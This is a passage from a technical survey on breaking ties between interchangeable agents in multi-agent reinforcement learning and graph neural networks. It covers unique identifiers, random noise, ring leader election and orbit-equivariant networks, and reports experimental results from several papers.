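Their experiment on shared weights is weaker evidence about ties. They compared HATRPO, their method for training agents with separate weights, with a shared-weight version on two simulated robots, one controlled by two agents and the other by six. The shared version ended with worse policies, and the gap was wider with six agents, as the example would suggest. The paper also reports that sharing made training noisier. But each agent controlled different joints of the same robot, so the agents probably had different jobs and were not interchangeable.

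### The symmetry of the task

In the example of the two halves, you can't tell from the communication graph alone which joint actions earn a reward. Wang and Lawry define symmetry for the whole decision problem, including the rewards and how the world responds to actions. A transformation renumbers the agents and may also relabel the states and each agent's actions and observations. It is a symmetry if, for every policy, transforming the policy and then computing each agent's expected future reward gives the same result as computing the rewards first and then transforming them. Two agents have the same structural agent type if a symmetry maps one to the other. These types are orbits, like those of a graph, but they depend on the whole task and stay the same throughout an episode.

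The easiest way to show that two agents have the same type is to find a transformation that exchanges them and leaves the transition probabilities, observation probabilities and rewards unchanged. Wang and Lawry prove that the existence of such a transformation is sufficient but not necessary. In their counterexample, exchanging two agents changes the probabilities of the next state, but the expected reward of every policy stays the same. They give no general algorithm for finding the types, so a designer has to look for the transformation by hand.

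A common reward does not make agents interchangeable. If two agents each choose 0 or 1 and both earn agent 1's choice, only agent 1's policy affects the reward, so the agents have different types. Combining individual rewards into a weighted team reward can create such a difference. Suppose each agent originally earns its own choice, so the two have the same type. They still do if both earn the sum of the choices. If both earn a weighted sum with weights 1 and 0, only agent 1's choice counts and their types differ. Wang and Lawry prove that agents of the same type keep the same type when the weights are equal within each type.

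Types and graph orbits can differ in both directions, and each case calls for a different remedy:

- Suppose two agents with identical observations earn two points if agent 1 chooses 1, and one more if agent 2 chooses 0. They share an orbit of the graph but have different types, because agent 1's choice is worth more and no relabelling of the actions changes that. A shared policy earns at most two of the three possible points. The observations lack something that matters to the task, and the designer should add it.
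- Two identical drones with different battery levels can have the same type but are in different orbits at that moment. A shared network suits them, because it can learn one response to a low battery and use it for either drone.
- The two drones over the empty field share both an orbit and a type. Either drone may go east, as long as the other goes west, so the designer has to introduce a difference that means nothing to the task.

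A symmetric task can lack an optimal equivariant policy, and Wang and Lawry do not claim that one always exists. Swapping the drones leaves their task unchanged, but every optimal plan treats them differently.

### When the same output means different actions

Wang and Lawry call a policy equivariant if it satisfies

$$\pi_{\sigma(i)}\big(\phi_i(a) \mid \Phi_i(h)\big) = \pi_i(a \mid h)$$

for the symmetries the designer has chosen. Here $h$ is what agent $i$ has observed and done so far, $\Phi_i(h)$ is the matching history for agent $\sigma(i)$, and $\phi_i$ translates agent $i$'s actions into agent $\sigma(i)$'s. The two agents have to choose corresponding actions, which need not have the same name. In their example, one agent turns right when it sees an obstacle on its left, and its mirror image turns left when it sees one on its right.

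Two robots meet head-on in a corridor, one facing north and the other south, and each must step aside. If both step to their own left, one moves west and the other east, and they pass. An equivariant network that outputs "left" or "right" can therefore solve the task by giving both robots the same output. If the outputs are compass directions and neither robot observes its own heading, an equivariant network sends both east or both west, and they block each other.

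The test for a task therefore has to use the actions as the network encodes them. In the corridor, every optimal joint action gives the robots different actions if the actions are compass directions. If the actions are relative to each robot's heading, "both left" is optimal and constant on the orbit. A designer can sometimes keep a tie from hurting performance by changing the action encoding in this way, without adding anything to the observations. For the drones over the empty field, turns relative to their own headings are enough if the drones start out facing different ways, but not if both face north.

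Relative actions can also spoil a task that needs agreement. If the same two robots, still facing each other, have to push the box between them north and both output "forward", they push against each other.

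## Breaking ties with identifiers or random noise

The two drones over the empty field have the same input, so no equivariant network with greedy actions can send one east and the other west. A designer can keep the network and change the input, either by putting a unique identifier, a different fixed number, into each drone's observation or by using random node initialisation, in which each drone adds freshly drawn random numbers to its observation. Either change puts the two drones in different orbits. Neither method needs much extra computation.

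### Unique identifiers

Designers usually write the identifier as a one-hot code, a list with one place per agent that holds a 1 in the agent's own place and 0 everywhere else. The two drones get (1, 0) and (0, 1). A network that uses the first entry as the score for east and the second as the score for west sends the first drone east and the second west from the first step, with greedy actions and no messages. It does the same thing every time. If the agents need to act alike, the network can give the identifier zero weight.

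Morris and colleagues prove two theorems about message-passing networks with identifiers. The first shows that for any equivariant function and any tolerance $\varepsilon$, some choice of weights reproduces the function to within $\varepsilon$. Identifiers therefore lift the limit set by colour refinement, and a network with them can separate all twelve agents of the Frucht graph. The second shows that if the designer chooses any outputs for each orbit, one per member, some choice of weights distributes them among the members, again to within $\varepsilon$. Both theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

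The method's main drawback is that an identifier carries no information about its agent. Four agents can receive the identifiers 1 to 4 in 24 ways, so one situation for the plain network becomes 24 different inputs. Suppose drone 1 always started west of drone 2 in training, and the network learned to send drone 1 west and drone 2 east. If an operator later swaps their starting positions, their paths cross. The network is still equivariant if each identifier moves with its agent, but reassigning the identifiers while the agents stay in place can change their actions.

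Ten identifiers can be assigned to ten agents in about 3.6 million ways. Morris and colleagues expect training to be slow because the network has to learn to handle all of them. Keeping one assignment throughout training avoids this problem, but the network may then learn behaviour that depends on which agent is number 3.

A one-hot code also fixes the size of the team, because a network built for four identifiers has no input for a fifth. *Capability-Aware Shared Hypernetworks for Flexible Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Coordination* (2025) includes a shared network with one-hot identifiers among its baselines and describes it as unable to generalise to robots absent from training. On simulated firefighting and mining tasks, that baseline needed less experience to learn than separate networks did, but its robots behaved more alike.

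Writing the identifier in binary makes the input shorter. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (2026) gives a shared policy each agent's binary identifier, along with the agent's own signal and a summary of its neighbours' actions. Ten binary digits are enough for 1,024 agents, so input length hardly limits team size. However, a policy trained with twelve agents has never received the thirteenth agent's identifier, so its training does not determine how it will respond to that identifier.

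### Private random numbers

With random node initialisation, every agent draws its numbers independently from the same distribution, often anew at every step. Two numbers drawn from a continuous range are equal with probability zero, so each agent is alone in its orbit. The drones can send each other their numbers and follow the rule that the one with the larger number flies east, even if they choose actions greedily.

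The exchange of numbers is essential. If each drone used only its own number, for instance by flying east when it is above 0.5, the drones would just be tossing coins, and they would part at most half the time. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, work out how much the exchange is worth. Suppose $n$ identical agents must choose $n$ different actions, and each draws $k$ random bits and broadcasts them. The best possible chance of success is the chance that all the bit strings differ:

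$$\Big(1 - \frac{1}{2^k}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{2}{2^k}\Big)\cdots\Big(1 - \frac{n-1}{2^k}\Big).$$

The probability that all agents draw different random strings is given by the birthday formula from the previous section, with the number of targets $K$ replaced by the number of strings $2^k$. A designer usually cannot add targets but can easily add bits. Four agents that independently sample from four targets all choose different ones with probability 0.094. If each agent first shares eight random bits, the probability rises to 0.977, and with sixteen bits it is 0.9999.

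Private noise has an advantage that identifiers lack, which is that the policy stays equivariant in distribution. Let $r$ be the list of the agents' random numbers and $f(G, r)$ the network's outputs. For any renumbering $\sigma$,

$$f(\sigma \cdot G,\, r) = \sigma \cdot f(G,\, \sigma^{-1} \cdot r).$$

The numbers are drawn independently from one distribution, so shuffling them does not change their joint distribution. The outputs for the renumbered team therefore have the same distribution as the renumbered outputs for the original team. Drone 1 is as likely to go east as drone 2, and no agent has a permanent role based on its place in a list. Each agent's input also has the same length for any team size.

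The drawback is that the network has to learn from observations that contain meaningless numbers, so the same situation looks different each time. A learned comparison of two numbers is also imprecise. Two numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 lie within 0.01 of each other about 2 per cent of the time, and a network that is not very sensitive will then give the two agents nearly equal scores. This is why the theorems of Morris and colleagues are slightly weaker for noise than for identifiers. They guarantee the right output to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1 - \delta$, and the designer can make both tolerances as small as desired.

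### Why one random number for everybody is not enough

If a base station broadcasts the number 0.73 to both drones, they remain tied because both labels gain the same entry. A rule such as "east if the number is above 0.5" sends both east.

Zhang, Combes and Yang (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking over Multiway Channels*, compare this with the case of numbered agents. If the broadcast is a random ordering of the tasks, agent $j$ can take the $j$th task, and no two agents collide. Identical agents have no index $j$, so they all compute the same value. A common random number can therefore rotate duties among agents that already have identifiers, but it cannot replace the identifiers.

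Where the agents have to agree, it is exactly what they need. Four tied agents that all read their target off one broadcast number agree every time, whereas independent sampling among eight targets gets them to agree once in 512 attempts. (The phrase "shared random bits", which Patil and colleagues use, means something else, namely bits that each agent draws for itself and then sends to the others.)

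### Handing out a list of actions

Morris and colleagues prove that noise can produce any list of outputs within an orbit by constructing a network that does it. Each agent's state has four entries: its random number, a code for its orbit, a counter that starts at 0, and an empty slot for its action. Computing the orbit code is an equivariant task, so by their first theorem on noise some network can do it.

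The network then repeats one round of message passing as many times as there are agents. In each round:

1. A summary of the whole team picks out the agent with the largest random number.
2. That agent takes an action from its orbit's list, at the position given by its counter, and sets its random number to 0.
3. Every other agent in the same orbit adds 1 to its counter.
4. Agents in other orbits do nothing.

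A last layer keeps only the action. Take a star graph with a hub and three leaves that all observe the same thing. The hub's list of actions contains only "stay", and the leaves' list is north, east, west. The random draws are 0.62 for the hub and 0.35, 0.91 and 0.48 for leaves A, B and C.

| Round | Largest number left | Its counter | Action it takes | Counters that go up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
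| 1 | Leaf B, 0.91 | 0 | North | A and C, to 1 |
| 2 | Hub, 0.62 | 0 | Stay | None |
| 3 | Leaf C, 0.48 | 1 | East | A to 2, B to 1 |
| 4 | Leaf A, 0.35 | 2 | West | B and C, to 2 |

Leaf B's counter keeps rising after B has acted, which does no harm because B's action is already in its slot. Other draws would assign the same three actions to different leaves, but each action would still go to exactly one leaf.

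When an agent takes its action, its counter equals the number of agents in its orbit that drew a larger number. If every agent hears from all the others, each can count these agents directly and determine its action after a single exchange. Morris and colleagues say that more efficient constructions exist, but they chose this one because it is easy to follow. In a team with limited radio range, the numbers must first travel across the whole graph. Finding the orbit code is also demanding, and the paper recommends that the message size times the number of rounds grow at least with the square of the number of agents.

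Identifiers can replace the random numbers in the same construction. The agent with the highest identifier then chooses first, so the same agent gets the first action on the list every time.

### Electing a leader by drawing numbers

The idea of breaking ties by letting the largest random number win is much older than graph networks. Angluin showed that identical deterministic machines in a ring cannot elect a leader. Itai and Rodeh then showed in *Symmetry Breaking in Distributed Networks*, first published in 1981, that the machines can do so if each has its own random number generator and knows how many machines there are.

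*Variations on Itai-Rodeh Leader Election for Anonymous Rings* (Fokkink and Pang, 2006) describes the version of the Itai-Rodeh algorithm for messages that may arrive after any delay. Messages travel one way round a ring of $n$ agents, all of which start out active.

1. Each active agent draws a number from 1 to $k$ and sends it round the ring, together with a count of the links travelled and a mark that says "clean".
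2. An active agent that receives a larger number than its own drops out and passes the message on. If the number is smaller, it discards the message. If the number equals its own but the message has not yet travelled $n$ links, it changes the mark to "dirty" and passes the message on.
3. A message that has travelled $n$ links is back with its sender. If the mark is clean, nobody else has the same number, and the sender becomes the leader. If it is dirty, the sender draws again and a new round starts among the tied agents.

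Four agents that draw from 1 to 4 have 256 possible outcomes. Exactly one agent holds the maximum in 144 of them, so the first round elects a leader with probability 0.56. In general, one agent holds $m$ and the other three hold less, which gives

$$4\sum_{m=1}^{k} \frac1k\Big(\frac{m-1}{k}\Big)^3 = \Big(1 - \frac1k\Big)^2.$$

If four agents each draw a random number from 1 to 100, the probability that exactly one of them has the highest number is 0.98. A failed round is still useful because it usually removes some of the agents. Suppose the numbers run only from 1 to 4 and the draws are 3, 1, 3 and 2. Only the two agents with a 3 draw again, and they tie again one time in four. With this range, an election among four agents takes 1.6 rounds on average.

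When four agents in a ring each draw a random number from 1 to 4, all four numbers differ only 9 per cent of the time. A unique maximum is more likely, and it is enough to give every agent an identifier. The agent that drew it becomes the leader and sends round a counter that each agent increases by one and uses as its identifier.

If the agents are synchronized, each message can be a single bit. In Itai and Rodeh's simplest algorithm, each of the $a$ remaining agents becomes a candidate with probability $1/a$, and each candidate sends one bit around the ring. Every agent counts the bits that pass. If there is one, its sender becomes the leader. If there are several, only the candidates continue, and if there are none, the same agents try again. By Itai and Rodeh's formula, four agents need 2.24 such phases on average, and the average never exceeds about 2.44 for a ring of any size.

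### When the agents do not know how many they are

Counting links in the election only works if the agents know $n$. Lecture notes from the University of Freiburg explain why randomness can't replace that knowledge. Suppose three agents in a ring draw 5, 2 and 8, and six agents in another ring draw 5, 2, 8, 5, 2, 8. Every agent in the larger ring receives the same messages as its counterpart in the smaller one, so if the smaller ring elects the agent that drew 8, the larger ring elects two leaders.

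Such a coincidence is unlikely in a ring of six, but a very long ring almost certainly contains some stretch of agents whose draws mislead them. Itai and Rodeh prove that no algorithm that stops can find the size of every ring with any fixed positive probability of being right. *Content-Oblivious Leader Election on Rings* (2024) extends this result to leader election, because a leader could count the ring by sending a message around it. Agents can still, with high probability, reach a state with one leader, but they never learn that the election is over.

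Agents can elect a leader without knowing their exact number $n$. Itai and Rodeh give an algorithm that always elects exactly one leader if the agents know a number $N$ with $N \le n < 2N$. If they know only an upper bound $U$ on $n$, they can draw random numbers from a range large enough to make equal numbers rare. *Non-Uniform Content-Oblivious Leader Election on Oriented Asynchronous Rings* (2025) proves that a randomised election then succeeds with probability at least $1 - U^{-c}$, for any constant $c$ the designer picks. For a team of robots, it is normally easy to write the largest possible team size into the program as $U$.

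Some agents cannot send messages and notice one another only when they collide, like radios that try to use the same channel. In the musical chairs scheme, each agent tries channels at random until it gets a reward, and then stays. If a collision never gives a reward, a reward proves that the agent is alone on its channel. Alternatively, agents can communicate random names through collisions and then rank them. Zhang and colleagues prove that musical chairs is more reliable as the number of attempts grows, when there are as many channels as agents and all channels have the same chance, below one, of rewarding a lone user. If a collision is rewarded as often as being alone, no scheme can break the tie.

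### What identifiers and noise did in practice: the 2022 experiments

Morris and colleagues tested both methods on six ways of learning to communicate: CommNet, TarMAC, DGN, IC3Net, T-IC3Net and MAGIC. In IC3Net, each agent also learns when to stay silent. T-IC3Net combines this with TarMAC's weighted messages, and MAGIC learns which agents should communicate with which. The evidence is early and comes from small networks and teams of four to ten agents.

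Each method ran in up to four versions. One was plain, one had one-hot identifiers, and two had noise that made up 25 or 75 per cent of the observation. The noise was redrawn at every step from a uniform distribution between −1 and 1. Each version had five training runs, or ten for Box Pushing, each from a different random start.

Each run's score is its best result across periodic evaluations of 100 episodes each. The paper justifies this by arguing that a user would deploy the best version of the network, but it also inflates every method's score. If a policy truly succeeds 90 per cent of the time, one evaluation has a standard error of three percentage points, so the best of many evaluations will be several points too high. Gaps of a few points between versions therefore mean little, and unstable methods benefit most from this scoring.

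**Drone Scatter.** This is the four-drone search from the previous section, on a field of 20 by 20 cells. The drones earn a reward for finding the target and another for staying far apart. The observation was too short for 25 per cent noise, so the only noisy version had 75 per cent. With greedy actions:

| Method | Distance apart: plain | Identifiers | Noise | Steps to finish: plain | Identifiers | Noise |
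|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 8.8 | 13.3 | 8.6 | 13.8 | 9.6 | 12.6 |
| DGN | 3.2 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 13.5 |
| IC3Net | 7.7 | 14.1 | 11.0 | 13.3 | 10.1 | 11.4 |
| MAGIC | 6.6 | 12.6 | 7.1 | 13.3 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| TarMAC | 8.7 | 12.1 | 9.0 | 13.7 | 11.0 | 12.2 |
| T-IC3Net | 7.3 | 13.5 | 10.9 | 14.0 | 10.6 | 11.7 |

Identifiers put the drones furthest apart with all six methods and gave the shortest searches. Noise shortened the search for four of the six and made almost no difference for DGN and MAGIC.

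One likely reason noise did worse is that it changed at every step. If the drone with the larger number flies east, the drones may swap directions when the numbers are redrawn, unless their recurrent networks remember which drone started in which role. A designer can avoid this by having each agent draw its number once per episode and keep it. The number then works like an identifier, and the policy is still equivariant in distribution.

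When the drones sampled their actions, adding noise no longer helped much. IC3Net took 11.9 steps with neither noise nor identifiers, 11.7 with noise and 10.1 with identifiers. For the other methods, adding noise also changed the result by at most 0.7 steps. Sampling already introduces randomness, because each drone remembers the moves it drew and this record serves as a random identifier.

If the four directions are equally likely, the drones' first moves are all different only 9 per cent of the time. After three steps there are 64 possible records, and all four drones have different ones with probability 0.91. The drones therefore usually become distinguishable within a few steps, but they have to move at random during those steps, whereas identifiers distinguish them before they move.

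In Box Pushing, ten robots have to clear either one large box or two small ones. Robots on a box can talk only to those right next to them, so colour refinement cannot tell the two layouts apart. The task does not require breaking ties.

Random noise can help because it lets an agent recognise its own message. Colour refinement cannot distinguish a ring of eight agents from two rings of four. But if each agent sends a private random number around its ring, the number returns after four links in a ring of four and after eight in a ring of eight.

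A large box moves only when all eight robots choose the same strong push. Each robot has nine possible actions, four of which are strong pushes, so random choices move the box about once in 11 million steps. The training therefore included 100 steps of expert demonstrations for every 500 steps of the robots' own.

Predator-Prey is an older benchmark that doesn't particularly need either method. Five predators with short sight must all reach a stationary prey. The table gives the average share of boxes cleared and the share of successful hunts.

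| Method | Boxes: plain | Identifiers | 25% noise | Hunts: plain | Identifiers | 25% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommNet | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| DGN | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| IC3Net | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| MAGIC | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| TarMAC | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| T-IC3Net | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

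In the box-pushing task, every method did better with 25 per cent noise than without noise, but only DGN's gain is clearly larger than the uncertainty in the averages. The task is also less strict than its design suggests, because robots with memory can alternate ordinary and strong pushes, which moves a box of either kind at least every second step. Several networks without noise cleared well over half of the boxes.

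In Predator-Prey, 25 per cent noise cut the success rates of CommNet and MAGIC by about half but barely reduced those of IC3Net and T-IC3Net. With 75 per cent noise, CommNet's success rate fell to 0.19 and MAGIC's to 0.11. The predators earn rewards only for being on the prey, so the network gets little feedback for learning that the random inputs are irrelevant. Morris and colleagues report that noisy versions generally learned more slowly, especially where rewards were rare.

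Results were similar on two versions of Traffic Junction, in which cars must cross without colliding. On the easy version, networks with identifiers or 25 per cent noise did about as well as the plain networks or better. On the harder version, DGN's cars crossed safely in every run with or without identifiers, but in only 62 per cent of runs with 25 per cent noise and 6 per cent with 75 per cent noise. IC3Net's score dropped from 0.97 to 0.80 with identifiers, the only clear case in which identifiers hurt performance. Morris and colleagues recommend identifiers for tasks that need ties broken and noise for tasks that need finer distinctions, but neither as a default.

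### What networks learn from arbitrary numbers

The theorems allow a network to use identifiers only to tell agents apart and to ignore the identifiers' values. Bechler-Speicher, Eliasof and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Invariance to Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks*, tested whether trained graph networks do this. They gave every node 64 random numbers as an identifier and drew new ones throughout training. After each pass through the data, they redrew the identifiers 10,000 times per example and measured how often the network gave its most common answer. A score of 1 means the values made no difference.

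The scores started high, when the networks hardly used the identifiers, and in most cases fell during training. On one set of molecules with two possible answers, a transformer network scored 0.50, the lowest possible score, which means the random identifiers made its answer for a molecule as unpredictable as a coin toss. Redrawing the identifiers during training is therefore not enough to make a network's answers independent of them.

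The remedy in the paper runs the network twice on each example, with different identifiers, and penalises differences between the two results at the last layer. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues prove that requiring the results to match at every layer would make the network no more expressive than one without identifiers. Requiring a match only at the last of three layers still lets the network detect triangles. The first two layers pass identifiers along, and the third checks whether an identifier has returned to the node it started from, which doesn't depend on the identifier's value. An earlier paper by the same group, *On the Utilization of Unique Node Identifiers in Graph Neural Networks* (2024), reports that such a penalty made networks generalise better and train faster.

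Without changes, this remedy does not break ties between interchangeable agents. If the outputs don't depend on the identifiers at all, they are an equivariant function of the original graph, so the theorem on orbits applies again and both drones would fly in the same direction. The remedy suits a network that has to separate agents in different orbits, such as the nodes of the Frucht graph.

*HyperMARL* (Tessera, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) measured how well training makes use of identifiers when teams need different actions. One of its games rewards agents for choosing different actions, and the other rewards them for choosing the same one. The agents played ten steps per episode and could see everyone's earlier actions. The table gives the mean reward over ten runs for a shared network with and without one-hot identifiers.

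| Agents | Different actions: shared | Shared with identifiers | Same action: shared | Shared with identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 8 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| 16 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

Identifiers helped in the game where agents had to differ, though they recovered only a small part of the possible reward, and they hurt in the game where agents had to match. Separate networks scored 0.88 with two agents and 0.64 with sixteen in the first game, so that game is learnable.

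Tessera and colleagues attribute the shortfall to conflicting updates. When two agents see the same thing but need to act differently, their updates push the shared weights that process the observation in opposite directions. To test this, they gave the network only the identifier, without the observation. It then did better in the first game at every team size, and the conflict between the agents' updates almost vanished. Most tasks can't be solved without observations, so this test helps explain the problem but doesn't fix it. The training was also short and used a basic learning algorithm, and a better algorithm might close some of the gap.

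*Emergent Coordination and Phase Structure in Independent Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) removed agent identifiers in one test, so all the agents had the same policy. The error in their reward predictions fell quickly, rose again, then declined slowly and noisily. The paper's explanation is that identical agents all make the same update, so a small random error in one direction is never averaged out.

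### Drawing a ranking at every step

When random noise is an ordinary input, the network must learn to use it to rank agents. Patil and colleagues build the ranking into the network instead. At every step, each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 and broadcasts it. When an agent combines information from its teammates, it ignores those with a smaller number than its own. The agent with the largest number attends to no teammates and decides from the tasks alone, while the agent with the smallest attends to all of them. All agents still share one set of weights.

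The first test was a game in which two agents earn a reward only if they choose different actions. The network with the ranking succeeded every time, with both greedy and sampled actions. Shared networks without the ranking scored 0.5 with sampled actions and 0 with greedy ones, as did the same network with its ranking removed. With three agents and three actions, the network with the ranking again scored 1.0, against 0.22 for sampling without it. Replacing the ranking with dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, worked no better than using no randomness.

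The paper's largest claim is that a network trained on simulated battles with a team of five units could, without further training, win 49.7 per cent of battles in a harder scenario with eight. The versions without the ranking or with dropout won none. The standard methods couldn't play the harder scenario because their output size is fixed.

This is weaker evidence about ties than it looks, because units in a battle stand in different places and see different enemies, so they are rarely tied, and because the result rests on one pair of scenarios. The ranking also hurt performance in the scenario the network trained on, where the network won 83 per cent of the battles and all the others won 100 per cent. In a food-gathering task, where new food keeps appearing at random places and makes the agents' situations differ, the network did about as well without the ranking.

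The method has trouble with larger teams in the pure tie-breaking game. A network trained with two agents and three actions failed completely when a third agent joined. With five agents and five actions, training did not converge. Random play earns a reward only when all five actions differ, which happens in 3.8 per cent of attempts, so the network has few successes to learn from. The ranking itself would work for any number of agents, so the limit is in training.

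Every agent must also have the same set of random numbers at the same step. Suppose two drones draw 0.7 and 0.3, and the message with 0.7 gets lost. The drone that drew 0.3 then sees no larger number, so both drones act as the leader and fly east. Fixed identifiers avoid this problem because the drones know them before takeoff.

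## Networks that share out different outputs within an orbit

Unique identifiers break ties between interchangeable agents, but they also remove the guarantee that an agent's action doesn't depend on how we number the agents. In a star with a hub and three leaves, a plain equivariant network gives the hub the same action under any numbering. With unique identifiers, the hub's action can depend on its number, even though no other agent is interchangeable with it. If only the leaves need to act differently from one another, it is better to keep the guarantee for the hub and relax it for the leaves.

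Morris and colleagues define a property of this kind in *Orbit-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks* (2024). A function $f$ is orbit-equivariant if

$$\{\!\{f(\sigma \cdot G)_{\sigma(v)} : v \in r\}\!\} = \{\!\{f(G)_v : v \in r\}\!\}$$

for every labelled graph $G$, every renumbering $\sigma$ and every orbit $r$ of $G$. Renumbering may change which agent of an orbit gets which output, but the orbit as a whole still gets the same outputs. For example, the three leaves always get north, east and west between them, and the hub always stays put.

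The paper's example has three nodes, one of which differs from the other two. In $G_1$ the different node is number 1, so the orbits are $\{1\}$ and $\{2,3\}$, and the function outputs (0, 1, 0). Swapping the numbers 1 and 2 gives $G_2$, with orbits $\{2\}$ and $\{1,3\}$, and the function outputs (0, 0, 1). In both graphs the different node gets 0, and one of the other two gets 0 while the other gets 1, as orbit-equivariance requires. Ordinary equivariance would also require the same node to keep the 1. Node 2 in $G_1$ is node 1 in $G_2$, so the output for $G_2$ would have to be (1, 0, 0).

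The max-orbit of a function is the largest number of different outputs it gives within any one orbit of any graph. It is 2 in this example, 3 for the leaves, and 1 for every equivariant function. Conversely, an orbit-equivariant function with max-orbit 1 is equivariant.

The definition constrains each orbit separately, so it doesn't coordinate outputs across orbits. Take the base station with two squad leaders, L with scouts a and b, and M with scouts c and d, and suppose one squad should go east and the other west. An orbit-equivariant function can keep the squads together under one numbering and send L east with a and c under another, because one leader and two scouts go east each time. *Symmetry Breaking and Equivariant Neural Networks* (Kaba and Ravanbakhsh, 2023) had already proposed a stricter condition called relaxed equivariance, which requires $f(\sigma \cdot G) = \sigma \cdot \alpha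 \cdot f(G)$ for some automorphism $\alpha$ of $G$. Every automorphism of this team moves the scouts along with their leader, so a function that meets this condition and keeps the squads together under one numbering does so under all of them.

### Two ways to build such a network

Morris and colleagues build two networks on this idea. Both start with an ordinary message-passing network, which gives the agents of an orbit equal outputs, and both use colour refinement to find the orbits. Orbit-Indiv-GNN then numbers the agents within each orbit:

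1. The message-passing network gives the hub of the star an output $h$ and each leaf an output $l$.
2. Colour refinement puts the hub in one class and the three leaves in another.
3. The program appends a number to each output, starting from 1 in each class. The hub now has $(h, 1)$ and the leaves have $(l, 1)$, $(l, 2)$ and $(l, 3)$.
4. A small shared network turns each of these into an action, with no further messages.

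Networks learn more easily from agents' numbers within their orbit than from their identifiers. If a team of ten has three tied agents, their identifiers can be any of 120 sets of three, but their numbers within the orbit are always 1, 2 and 3.

The other design, $m$-Orbit-Transform-GNN, computes a default output and a list of exceptions for each orbit. If there are $o$ possible labels, the message-passing network gives every node $m$ blocks of $o+1$ scores. The first block holds the default. Each later block holds a replacement for one particular node. If the last score in that block is the largest, the node keeps the default.

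In the paper's example, there are two labels and three blocks, and four tied nodes all compute

$$[1,0,0],\quad [0,1,9],\quad [0,1,0].$$

The default is (1, 0), so all four nodes start with the first label. Block 2 is for the second node of the orbit in numerical order. The block's largest score is its last, 9, so this node keeps the default. Block 3 is for the third node, and its largest score is the middle one, so this node changes to (0, 1). The fourth node has no block and keeps the default. This network cannot give an orbit more than $m$ different outputs.

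Both designs are orbit-equivariant only on graphs where colour refinement finds the true orbits. On a triangle beside a separate square, refinement puts all seven nodes into one class, and the program numbers them from 1 to 7. The triangle's nodes may get 1, 2 and 3 when the graph's nodes are listed in one order, and 7, 2 and 3 when they are listed in another.

### A loss that sorts before it compares

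A loss function that compares the network's outputs with the training targets node by node is too strict here. If the targets for two tied drones are east and west and the network outputs west and east, both drones count as wrong.

Morris and colleagues therefore sort the predicted labels of each orbit, sort its target labels, and pair the two lists by position. In their example, four tied nodes have predictions 0, 2, 1, 3 and targets 3, 2, 0, 1. Compared node by node, only the second prediction is correct. Both lists sort to 0, 1, 2, 3, so all four predictions count as correct after sorting.

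Sorting is fast, but it doesn't always find the best pairing. If the predictions are 0, 0, 1, 3, the sorted pairs are 0–0, 0–1, 1–2 and 3–3. Two nodes count as wrong, although changing one 0 to a 2 would correct the whole orbit. The loss also ignores links between orbits, so it wouldn't penalize the mixed-up squads above.

### The 2024 results on molecules

Morris and colleagues tested the designs on graphs of molecules, with atoms as nodes. In the drug task, the network can replace at most one atom to make the molecule dissolve as little as possible in fat. Only 156 of the 961 molecules need different outputs for atoms in the same orbit.

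The other two tasks were designed to need symmetry breaking in every graph. The network must find the largest orbit or orbits and label all other nodes 0. In the two-label task, one node in each largest orbit must get the label 2 and the orbit's other nodes must get 1. In the six-label task, the nodes in each largest orbit must together get all the labels from 1 to 6, and if the orbit has more than six nodes, the extra ones get 1. Each of these two tasks has 1,000 graphs.

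The table gives the percentage of test graphs that each network solved completely, averaged over ten random seeds. Each run held out a tenth of the graphs for testing.

| Network | Drug task | Two labels | Six labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, equivariant | 52.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Unique identifiers | 66.1 | 20.0 | 66.8 |
| Random noise | 63.6 | 0 | 44.9 |
| Numbers within orbits | 69.9 | 51.9 | 83.4 |
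| Default and exceptions | 57.1 | 47.9 | 10.6 |

The zeros for the plain network follow from the theorem on orbits, so running it on those tasks was unnecessary. The noisy network labelled 75 per cent of the nodes correctly in the two-label task but solved no graphs, because a graph counts as solved only if every node is correct.

Numbering within orbits did best on all three tasks, beating identifiers by 32 and 17 points on the two that always need symmetry breaking. Its four-point lead over the exceptions design on the two-label task is about 1.6 standard errors, so the two may be equally good there. The exceptions design did far worse with six labels, as predicted in the paper, because its output length grows in proportion to $m$.

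The drug task is a weaker test of how well networks break ties. An equivariant network could in principle solve the 84 per cent of molecules that need no symmetry breaking, but even the best network solved only 70 per cent, so much of the difficulty must come from something else. The six-label scores may also overstate how well the networks perform. Few molecules have an orbit of six, so Morris and colleagues added altered copies of those molecules to the dataset, and similar structures could appear in both training and test graphs.

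### What this means for teams

These results are evidence that a network learns to share out a list of outputs more easily from numbers within an orbit than from arbitrary identifiers. A team that has to fill a fixed list of roles faces the same problem, but agents usually learn from a reward, whereas the molecule networks learned from correct answers. The sorting loss therefore doesn't apply directly to agents, and they often don't need it, since a reward for searching a field is the same whichever drone goes east.

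A molecule also needs labelling only once, while a team's orbits change as it moves. Suppose leaves 1, 2 and 3 of the star are flying north, east and west, and leaf 1 spots a target. Leaf 1 is now alone in its orbit and the other two are renumbered 1 and 2, so the leaf flying east may turn north halfway through its search. The agents can prevent this by remembering their original numbers.

Morris and colleagues list a further limitation that arises with real sensors. Two drones with battery levels of 0.50 and 0.52 are in different orbits, so both get the number 1 and the network must rely on the small difference in battery level to tell them apart. Rounding the readings before colour refinement would put the drones back into one class.

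### Symmetry-breaking sets

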